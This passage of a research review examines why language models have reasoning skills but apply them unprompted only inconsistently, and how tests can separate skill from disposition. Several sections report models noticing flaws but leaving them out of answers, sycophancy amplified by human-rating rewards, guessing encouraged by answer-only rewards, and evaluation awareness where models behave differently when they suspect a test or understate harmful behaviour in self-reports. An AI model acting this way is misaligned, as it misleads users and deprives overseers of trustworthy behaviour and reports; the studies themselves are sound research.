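Unwillingness is the best explanation when a model has noticed a problem and the right response would be easy. A model that has just described a contradiction in its chain of thought can clearly report it in one sentence of its answer. This explanation fits about half of the missed flaws in RPCBench, which models identified in their reasoning but didn't mention in their answers. It also fits Claude Fable 5's write-up in Epoch AI's test, and the research agents that noticed a missing gene but gave the usual answer.

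Low alertness best explains why the other half of the flaws in RPCBench never appeared in the models' reasoning. The models could probably have spotted most of them, since noticing that a restaurant's listed hours contradict the user takes little skill. The models also tend to check themselves less on ill-structured problems, which again suggests low alertness.

Shallow skill explains more than the term "knowing-doing gap" implies. It fits the poor recognition of biases in real posts, the confusion of sound arguments with fallacies and much of what went wrong in STOCKTAKE. It may also account for some of Gemma's choices in the bandit problem. In these cases the model had the definition, the diagnosis or the numbers but couldn't reliably carry out the further step needed to use them, and asking it to be more careful would not have given it that ability.

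Base rates are the hardest case to diagnose. A model that writes a confident letter to the taxi company without the base rate may not have thought of it, may have thought of it and left it out, or may be unable to choose the right one. The letter would be the same in all three cases, and the experiments on base rates don't distinguish between them.

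## Why does training produce the skill without the habit?

Developers mostly train language models on tasks with clear requirements, so the models get little practice in recognising when an unmentioned norm applies. Four more specific causes are plausible: the training text, rewards for correct answers, human ratings, and stock responses to familiar questions. Experiments on small models support parts of the first three explanations, while the evidence for the fourth is more indirect.

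### Textbooks and ordinary writing

In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in each kind of text. After describing a rise in sales that followed an advertising campaign, a statistics textbook will probably warn about other causes, while a company memo will probably credit the campaign. To predict both texts well, a model has to follow the norm in one and break it in the other. When a user later asks for a memo, the model writes what memos usually contain.

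In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky found that a model's biases depend more on its pretraining than on its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each once on its own instruction data and once on the other's, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

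However, the resemblance was loose. On a scale where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as pretraining text, so the experiment can't show which texts are responsible.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) changed the text a model was trained on. They searched 200,000 mathematical documents from the web for verification (checking a result) and backtracking (giving up an approach that isn't working). Both were infrequent, and Tsui likewise found few signs of self-correction in ordinary fine-tuning data. They then continued the pretraining of a small Llama model on 8.3 million tokens of text with many examples of these habits, and trained a second copy on the same amount of text with few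 examples. After identical reinforcement learning on a number puzzle, the copy trained on text with many examples did much better.

Training text therefore affects which habits a model can develop. But neither experiment tests whether a model learns to follow reasoning norms in textbooks but not in memos. A more direct test would give a model the same problem twice, once as an exercise and once as a request for a memo.

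### Rewards for correct answers

In reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, an automatic checker usually scores only the final answer, so a model that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that considered the alternatives. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single score for a whole attempt reinforces wrong steps in successful attempts and penalises right steps in failed ones.

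Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied how such training changes a model's use of its chain of thought. They cut off the reasoning at different points and made the model answer immediately. If the answer was the same wherever they cut, the model had settled on it before reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, and in 19 of them its answers came to depend less on the written reasoning. Dependence reliably increased only in puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Rewards for correct answers may therefore encourage real reasoning mainly when the model can't succeed without it.

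Settling on an answer early doesn't necessarily break a norm, so unanswerable questions give clearer evidence. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) altered mathematics problems so that they no longer had a single answer. In one, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that detail, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

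The usual reward encourages guessing because it gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so it is never worse than "I don't know", however small p is.

After training on ordinary problems, all four models that Song and colleagues tested said "I don't know" less often, and none said it for more than 2% of the altered problems. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, three of the four models gave that reply to between 73% and 90% of the altered problems. This is good evidence that the reward caused the drop. Every question told the model to say so if it didn't know the answer, so the usual training had weakened even a prompted behaviour.

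Rewarding the reasoning steps can help if training also rewards the answers. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small Qwen model scored 0.40 for valid reasoning when trained with rewards for answers alone, 0.22 with rewards for steps alone, and 0.60 with a mixture of the two.

### Ratings that favour agreement

Developers also have people compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They use its scores as the reward. If raters like answers that go along with the user, training will produce more of them. For example, if the user implied that the website redesign was to blame, raters may find a memo giving that explanation more helpful than one casting doubt on it. This tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

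Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a bias among raters carries over to the model. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer gets one score and every correcting answer gets another. If raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability q, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores, then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (q / (1 − q))^β

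Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. After training, the model will agree 39% of the time if β is 1, and 76% if β is 5.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. Human ratings are therefore not always lower for answers that object. Overall, though, a model trained with such rewards agreed with users more than it had before.

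Agreeing with a user can also be reasonable, because an opinion may be evidence. To separate reasonable agreement from deference to the user, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as a conversation ending in a certain way. They compared prompts with no opinion, prompts in which a named person believed the outcome would occur, and prompts in which the user believed it. If the model's estimate rises more when the opinion is the user's than when it is the named person's, the opinion alone can't explain the extra rise.

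This extra rise was small for GPT-4o-mini. If its estimate was 50% without any opinion, the user's opinion would raise it to about 60%, but a third person's opinion would produce most of the same rise. The part specific to the user was equivalent to a rise from 50% to 52%. The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, but for Llama 3.2 3B the user-specific part was equivalent to a rise from 50% to 65%. These figures may understate sycophancy, because mentioning only a third person's opinion can hint that the user shares it.

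Atwell and colleagues also measured whether agreeing with the user made the models less rational. They gave each model a piece of evidence about the outcome and, like Vitali and Banaji, used Bayes' rule to work out the answer that the model's own figures implied. The user's opinion usually pushed a model further from that answer if it had already overreacted to the evidence, but closer if it had underreacted, so a sycophantic model can look more rational by accident.

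BASIL measures sycophancy but doesn't trace it to human ratings. Sycophancy also can't explain failures where the user has no opinion for the model to agree with, such as when a model tests only examples that fit its own guess in the number game.

### Familiar questions and stock answers

A question may resemble a common one so closely that the model gives the answer to the common one. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) gives the example of someone who has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. Walking is usually sensible for such a short distance, but this person has to drive to return the car.

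Tang gave 100 questions of this kind to eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking answered 80.3% correctly, GPT-5.4 70.7% and GPT-4o 39.7%. The models averaged 40% on questions like the one about the rental car, which were among the hardest. Tang argues that the models know the car must be present but don't use that knowledge.

This is plausible, but Tang didn't test it by asking the models about the missing fact directly. Extended thinking raised accuracy by only about three points. Tang also reports that it lowered accuracy in some categories, but those results are probably based on too few responses to interpret. The paper describes ten runs per question, but it also gives a total of 300 responses per model, and the percentages fit three runs. With three runs, each category would have 15 responses, so a 20-point drop would be a difference of three answers.

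Zhang and Li come closer to showing the mechanism. They replaced familiar gene names with codes, which made research agents follow the data more often.

### What experiments have tested

| Cause | What experiments support | What is only plausible | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Pretraining influences later biases, and text rich in checking makes that habit easier to train | Models learn to follow norms in textbooks and drop them in other writing | Models do equally well when the same problem appears as an exercise and as a memo |
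| Rewards for answers | Models become less likely to say that they can't answer | Models also become less likely to seek counterevidence or base rates | Rewarding those habits as well makes no difference |
| Human ratings | Some reward models favour agreement, and training on their scores can increase it | Raters' taste for direct answers makes models leave out doubts | Models without this training leave out just as many |
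| Familiar patterns | Hiding familiar names makes agents follow the data more | Models have the knowledge they need for BrainBench's questions | Models also fail when asked about the missing fact directly |

### Learning when to use a skill

Reinforcement learning may improve reasoning mainly by teaching models when to use skills they already have. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by comparing base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions trained to reason at length. Their method has three steps:

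1. Sort the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, using patterns in its internal activity.
2. For each kind, find a change to the base model's internal activity that makes it reason in that way. Applying such a change is called steering.
3. Let the base model solve new problems. Where the two models would choose different next tokens, use the trained model's activity to decide which kind of reasoning to steer towards.

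The result is the share of the performance gap that steering closes:

share recovered = (steered − base) / (trained − base)

On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored 61.1%, and the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8%. Steering the base model raised its score to 81.8%, closing 60% of the gap. Across four pairs of models and three sets of problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap on average, although it changed only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Steering in random directions made the base models worse.

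For models trained by distillation, steering recovered far less. The paper reports an average of 11%, which matches its results only if the average includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four models trained by distillation alone average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches when to use existing ones. They acknowledge that their steering method may work less well on distilled models.

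The experiment doesn't separate "how" from "when" as cleanly as the title suggests. The trained model runs alongside the base model and picks when to steer it. Picking the right moment to check an equation may require noticing that the equation looks wrong, which is part of the skill. The tests also covered only mathematics.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, had more control over what their model had learned. They trained versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or either way at random. Each method suits one type of puzzle. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the version trained on both methods used the one that suited each puzzle and solved at least 95%. The versions trained on only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% and never learned the other.

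### Habits that rewards can strengthen

Gandhi and colleagues found that a model's existing habits affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and backtrack, while Llama rarely did either.

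The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples that showed these habits, along with setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but had wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct answers, while examples of the same length filled with placeholder text didn't help. Llama evidently needed the examples to teach it a way of working, which reinforcement learning could then reward when it led to a correct answer.

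When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. This suggests that training strengthens a habit only if the model already uses it sometimes and doing so raises the score. Looking for other causes of a fall in sales may meet neither condition, since ordinary memos rarely include it and no automatic checker scores the result.

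### Does reinforcement learning also add new skill?

Some experiments suggest that models can learn to combine steps in longer chains than those they were trained on. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second problem needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 74% after this training, compared with 46% after training on single problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could also solve puzzles with more numbers, using combinations of steps that they hadn't seen in training.

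Other experiments found limits to reinforcement learning. In *OMEGA* (2025), it strengthened separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used chains of four operations on strings of letters. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%, apparently because the model produced too few correct attempts to learn from. When supervised training had first brought accuracy to about 40%, reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%.

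The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new skill, since joining two familiar operations could be called a new skill or a new use of old ones. Whether a skill looks new also depends on how many attempts the original model gets. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model succeeded on only about 24% of single attempts, but it solved all 29 problems when given 64 attempts at each, so it could already solve them before training. However, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 6% chance of solving it within 64, so the same test would usually suggest that training had added the skill.

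## How can a test measure the disposition rather than the skill?

A test can separate disposition from skill by giving a model the same tasks several times, with less help each time. Performance with full instructions shows what the model can do, and performance without hints shows how much of that it does unprompted. The test also needs items with sound reasoning, to measure how often the model objects when it shouldn't.

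### A test for one norm

Suppose the norm is to consider other causes before accepting an explanation. A flawed item could be the request for a memo on falling sales, with data that don't show whether the website redesign was to blame. In the matching sound item, the company showed the new site to a random half of its visitors, and only that half bought less. A good memo questions whether the redesign was to blame in the first case and accepts that it was in the second.

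The researcher runs four steps in separate conversations:

1. Ask for the norm, for example by asking what to check before concluding that a change caused a fall in sales.
2. Give the task with an instruction to apply the norm: "Check whether anything else could explain the fall, and say so in the memo."
3. Give the task with a neutral cue: "Check your work."
4. Give the task with no cue.

Steps two to four include all the items, flawed and sound. The table shows how to interpret a model's results on the flawed ones.

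| With the instruction | With the neutral cue | With no cue | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model lacks the skill |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | It can apply the norm but doesn't realise that this task calls for it |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | It finds the problem if it checks, but doesn't check unless asked |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | It has the disposition as well as the skill |

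The first step separates models that don't know the norm from models that know it but can't use it.

The neutral cue reveals less than the instruction, but it may still suggest that something is wrong. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models stopped suspecting a test when the prompt no longer included instructions about the model's own thinking. Those scenarios were about misconduct by AI agents, so the result may not apply to memos. But if "Check your work" does make a model suspect a trap, the model will probably object more often to sound items too, and the controls will show this.

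A test has to include sound problems as controls with every cue. The Premise Critique Bench includes sound problems but never combines them with its warning, so it can't show whether the warning also caused false alarms.

### Counting only the items a model can solve

A model that questions only 40% of the flawed memos, with or without the instruction, is already using all the skill it has. The test should therefore report the unprompted rate among the items that the model solves when prompted:

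share of skill used = (items solved both prompted and unprompted) / (items solved when prompted)

Chance can make this share look too low, because models can give different answers to the same request. Suppose a model questions each flawed memo 70% of the time, with or without the instruction. Of the memos it questions in the prompted run, it will question only about 70% in the unprompted run, which looks like a loss of 30% although the instruction made no difference. Running the prompted version twice solves this problem. The model will also question about 70% of those memos in the second prompted run, so comparing that run with the unprompted one correctly shows no gap.

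An objection should count as a solution only if it identifies the actual flaw. Otherwise a model that objects often will pass some items by luck.

### Readier to object, or better at finding flaws?

Suppose a model reviews 200 flawed and 200 sound memos. With no cue, it flags 80 of the flawed memos and 10 of the sound ones. With the instruction, it flags 140 of the flawed memos and 60 of the sound ones. The instruction raised the share of flaws caught from 40% to 70%, but it also raised false alarms from 5% to 30%.

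Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception, distinguishes two reasons for such a change. It assumes that each item produces an internal signal of some strength, and that the model objects when the signal passes a threshold. Flawed items produce stronger signals on average, but some sound items produce stronger signals than some flawed ones. A model can catch more flaws by distinguishing flawed items from sound ones better or just by lowering its threshold.

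If H is the share of flawed items it flags and F is the share of sound items it flags, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination, or how well the model tells flawed items from sound ones. The second, c, measures the threshold, and a positive value means the model is reluctant to object. With the instruction, d′ is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. With no cue, it is −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.39.

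| | With the instruction | With no cue |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items flagged (H) | 70% | 40% |
| Sound items flagged (F) | 30% | 5% |
| All items judged correctly | 70% | 67.5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | 0.95 |

The instruction made the model more likely to object but no better at telling flawed memos from sound ones. With only 200 memos of each kind, the drop in d′ could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the instruction made the model worse at this. The formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion varies equally among flawed and sound memos. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory without this assumption. If suspicion varies about 1.4 times as much among flawed memos as among sound ones, the same ability to tell the two kinds apart would produce both columns of the table exactly.

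The instruction's value depends on how common flaws are. Suppose 100 memos in 1,000 are flawed. With the instruction, the model flags 70 of these and 270 sound ones, so only 21% of its objections are right. With no cue, it flags 40 flawed memos and 45 sound ones, so 47% are right. The instruction may still be worthwhile if a missed flaw costs the company a lot and a needless objection takes only a minute to read.

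### Two models with the same accuracy and opposite faults

Real models can differ in threshold while discriminating about equally well. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to use a tool, such as a search function. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The accuracy figures alone would not have shown that Gemma needed to use the tool more often and Phi less often.

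Accuracy can mislead even more when the sound items are scored alone. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of how well models judge where a photo was taken, notes that a model that always answers no correctly rejects every false claim, even if it cannot tell locations apart.

Dong and colleagues also built their own test of when to act. In one set of questions, a room is either very dry or dangerously wet, and the model has to say whether using a humidifier is wise. A model that knows what a humidifier does still has to consider the state of the room. The researchers gave 1,880 questions of this kind to 44 open models. Larger models in a family were generally better at telling the two kinds of situation apart, but size didn't determine their thresholds for acting. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one was too reluctant to act and the other too ready.

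The researchers also shifted the threshold directly by changing a model's internal activity. On the tool benchmark, one such change raised the Mistral model's rate of tool use from 37% to 55%, but the model's accuracy fell by about three points.

To check whether models were reluctant to act or just preferred the word "No", the researchers reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. A preference for "No" explained most of the apparent reluctance in 4 of the 16 models tested this way. A test of reasoning norms that relies on yes-or-no questions would need the same check.

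A model's threshold in one test is also a poor predictor of its threshold in another. Thresholds on the humidifier questions had almost no correlation with thresholds on three of four other benchmarks. A model that readily objects to a faulty premise may still rarely ask for a missing base rate, so each norm needs its own test.

*Represented but misread* (2026) describes a way to check whether the theory fits a model. Models were asked whether texts came from people or from AI, while the order of the answer options and the stated share of AI texts (20%, 50% or 80%) varied. If the theory fits, these changes should move the threshold without affecting discrimination. A test of reasoning norms could likewise tell the model how many memos are flawed, but only in the prompted version, because this information is itself a hint.

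### Too little and too much of a tendency

Signal detection measures a threshold within one set of items. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to place a model's tendency on a scale that applies across tasks. Too little or too much of a tendency can cause failure, whereas standard models of test scores assume that more ability is always better.

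In one example, the choice is between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average ($15, compared with $10 and $5). A slightly too cautious player takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500.

Each item therefore has a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If θ is the model's tendency, the chance of success is

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

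where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), r is half the width of the interval, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. The first factor falls towards zero when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second does so when it has too much. The number a sets how steeply success falls at the limits. Using a′ and dividing by σ(a′r)² make the chance of success exactly 1 at the midpoint and roughly one half at either limit.

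Suppose θ is the tendency to question explanations, and a memo has limits of −1 and 3, with a = 1. Then r is 2 and a′ is e^0.5, or about 1.65. For a model with a tendency of −2,

P(success) = σ(−1.65) × σ(8.24) / σ(3.30)² ≈ 0.161 × 1.000 / 0.930 ≈ 0.17

This model will usually write the memo without questioning the explanation. The chance of success is 1 at the midpoint, θ = 1, and 0.54 at −1 or 3. At 4 it is again 0.17, because the model questions so much that the user never gets a usable memo.

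A model can fail a sound memo only by questioning it too much, so a test needs both flawed and sound memos to show whether the model's tendency to question is too weak or too strong. The method works less well for a model that can't tell the two kinds apart, because the model will fail some of each and no single value of θ will fit its answers.

### How well the propensity model predicts behaviour

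Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 models on four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being introverted, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge (ultracrepidarianism). They tested each tendency with about 250 multiple-choice items, which were easy so that failures would reflect the tendency rather than a lack of skill. GPT-4.1 set the limits for each item using a written scale from −3 to 3.

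The researchers then tested whether such limits help predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions, each with a short passage, and half of the passages didn't contain the answer. For each model, a classifier predicted success from the skills a question required, either alone or together with the question's limits for ultracrepidarianism.

They scored the predictions by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding the limits raised the average score across models from about 0.67 to 0.69. On six benchmarks not designed to measure tendencies, adding limits for three tendencies raised the score by 0.019 when the classifier had to predict results on a benchmark it hadn't seen. When it had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the improvement was only 0.0015, which could be chance.

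These improvements are small, so the skills a question required and its limits for these tendencies still left much of the models' success unpredicted. The classifiers also used each question's limits, not the model's own θ. The results therefore suggest that the limits contain useful information, but they are weaker evidence that a model's score on one test predicts its behavior elsewhere.

### A battery without scales for reasoning norms

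*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, need for power, the Big Five personality traits, altruism, Machiavellianism and ten basic values. None concerns seeking counterevidence or using base rates. The closest are ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on subjects outside one's knowledge), openness and conscientiousness, but a conscientious model could still work carefully on the wrong explanation.

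GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 items, and GPT-5.1 then set limits for each item without seeing GPT-4o's intended limits. Both limits matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level for 83.2%. This shows that the two models interpret the scales similarly, but not that the scales measure what they should. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the limits have no ground truth, and they don't use the battery to measure any AI system.

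Romero and colleagues invite other researchers to add scales to their battery. A scale for seeking counterevidence could run from −3, for a model that accepts the first explanation whatever the data show, to 3, for one that never reaches a conclusion. But the battery's format would not suit it, because each item states a goal and offers three options. An option such as "find out whether sales also fell in the shops" would tell the model what to consider, so a scale for unprompted reasoning would need free-text answers. Romero and colleagues also warn that a proposed tendency may turn out to be a capability, and seeking counterevidence is partly a capability.

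### When the model recognises the test

When a model recognises that it is being tested, that recognition acts as a prompt. The model may suspect a trap and check a memo more carefully than it would for a real user, so the test would overestimate its disposition to check. But it may instead treat the task as an exam question with one expected answer, and correct a faulty premise without mentioning it to reach that answer.

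*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) classifies a model's thought that a question comes from an exam or benchmark separately from its thought that the user is testing it. The first thought may matter more for tests of reasoning norms, because exam questions usually have sound premises.

Leading models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models.

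These results measure skill rather than disposition, because the models had to consider whether each transcript was a test. The researchers acknowledge this and leave open whether models notice tests unprompted. The results also depended heavily on how the question was worded. On two sets of test tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always identified the transcripts as tests when asked where they came from, but almost never when asked about the motivation behind them.

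Reading a model's chain of thought will probably miss some cases where the model suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that internal activity in each of six open models distinguished test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. But for each model, at least 93.9% of answers to test questions showed no sign that the model suspected a test. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Real messages and test questions differ in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

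Most evidence that suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from safety tests. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), models that mention being tested tend to refuse more requests and get inflated safety scores. The effect on whether models apply reasoning norms could be different.

Researchers can check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested explains a result by leaving out the answers in which the model mentions a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports such a check on 15 models. For 11 of them, less than 5% of the reasoning mentioned a test in any condition, and those cases didn't explain the study's main result. The check can't detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

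Another option is to suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write a certain kind of programming note more often when it believed it was in a test. Changing its internal activity made it behave during tests as it did in ordinary use. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most leading models, but they can still make the tasks more plausible. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that implausible tasks caused suspicion and that the realism of the surrounding scenario mattered less.

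### Items the model remembers

A model may recognise a test item even if it doesn't suspect it is being tested. If it remembers that a puzzle contains a trick, it will find the trick with or without a cue, and the gap between its prompted and unprompted performance will look smaller than it is. Zhang and Li's research agents similarly relied on memory when they recognised the names of genes.

Matched pairs provide some protection against remembered answers, because the same answer can't be right for both the flawed and the sound memo. Dong and colleagues' humidifier questions had the same advantage. They also calculated the right answers from a rule about each tool's effect, so they could easily generate new questions. Changing only the names and numbers may not be enough to disguise a well-known puzzle.

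### Models as judges

Free-text answers are expensive for people to score, so researchers often use another model to decide whether a memo questioned the explanation. The judge makes two kinds of mistake: it misses real objections and sees objections where there are none. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for both. If p is the share of memos that the judge counts as objecting, the corrected share is

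(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the share of real objections that the judge recognises, and q₀ is the share of memos without an objection that it classifies correctly. Researchers estimate both from a sample that people have also scored.

Even a good judge can distort the results when false alarms are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments made similar points. It correctly classified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others. Suppose a judge with these error rates had scored the 400 memos in the earlier example. Correcting for its errors would change the unprompted rates from 40% to 44% for flawed memos and from 5% to 2% for sound ones, raising d′ from 1.39 to about 1.87.

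People have to score a fairly large sample of the answers. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge counts 30% of answers as correct, and recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. People then have to score about 200 answers to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, even if the judge scores an unlimited number.

The correction can also fail if the judge's error rates depend on which model's answers it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with biology questions and measured the judge's quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence.

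The same problem could arise between prompted and unprompted answers from a single model. When told to look for other causes, the model may write memos with a clearly labelled list of doubts, while without the instruction it may mention a doubt only in a clause in the middle of a paragraph. A judge that misses those clauses would make the gap look too large. Human raters should therefore score a sample of answers from each version of the test.

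Judging a chain of thought may be even harder. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used models to look for reasoning that expressed suspicion about planted information. The researchers checked the highest-scoring cases themselves and found many false positives, even from GPT-5.4.

### Prompts that shift the tendency

The same model can have different tendencies in different products, because developers give it standing instructions in a system prompt. To measure how far such instructions can shift a tendency, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote seven system prompts for each one, from strongly against it to strongly in favour. For most combinations of model and tendency, the measured value followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least .9. The exceptions included Nemotron on introversion, with a correlation of only .12.

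The system prompt can affect how often a model applies a reasoning norm unprompted, so that rate is meaningful only together with the system prompt. For example, a company might tell its assistant to be brief and avoid unrequested comments. This instruction contains nothing about base rates or other causes, but it could stop the assistant from mentioning them. Testing a model with several ordinary system prompts would show how much its disposition depends on the prompt.

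The model's role in the task also matters. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared how nine models behaved when they made decisions themselves, gave advice and carried out tasks. A model's behaviour in one role correlated with its behaviour in another at .76 on average, but the correlations ranged from .37 to .97. A model that questions an explanation when a user asks for advice might not question it when told to put it in a memo.

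### Why asking the model isn't enough

Models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour poorly, so asking a model how often it considers other explanations is not a good substitute for observing whether it does, though asking would be much easier. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave models 300 questionnaire items about behaviour specific to language models, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. People rated 2,500 samples of the models' actual behaviour. The average correlation between the questionnaires and these ratings was .09. Self-reports were more accurate for verbosity, with a correlation of .40.

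Contreras also found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness agreed better with model judges' ratings (.53) than with people's (.18), which is a reason not to use a model judge to validate self-reports. Models may share assumptions about what responsive behaviour looks like that people don't share.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports an average correlation of .04 between what models said they would do in a situation and what they did. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour raised the correlation only to .22.

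In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher self-ratings on several traits generally went with lower behaviour scores within the same model. None of these studies covered seeking counterevidence or using base rates, but they give little reason to expect models to describe those habits more accurately.

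## Can training instil the disposition?

Training has made small language models follow particular reasoning norms more often, in some cases on tasks that never mention the norm. The improvement sometimes carried over to similar tasks. None of the experiments below tested whether training a model on one norm also made it more likely to apply another.

Researchers have trained models on their own prompted behaviour and on pairs of sound and fallacious arguments, and have rewarded them for good results. Developers have also trained models on written principles, but mostly to change how they behave rather than how they reason.

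### Training a model on its own prompted behaviour

Jhaveri and colleagues used distillation to make models follow the Think-in-Opposites advice in the number game (reverse one feature of an example and test the result) without having it in the prompt. They proceeded in four steps:

1. A teacher model plays 1,600 games of 45 rounds with the advice in its prompt.
2. The researchers keep the teacher's reasoning and proposed triple from every round, including rounds from games it failed to solve. They leave out its guesses about the rule, because they want to teach exploration.
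3. They replace the prompt with the ordinary instructions, which don't contain the advice.
4. They train a student model to reproduce the teacher's text.

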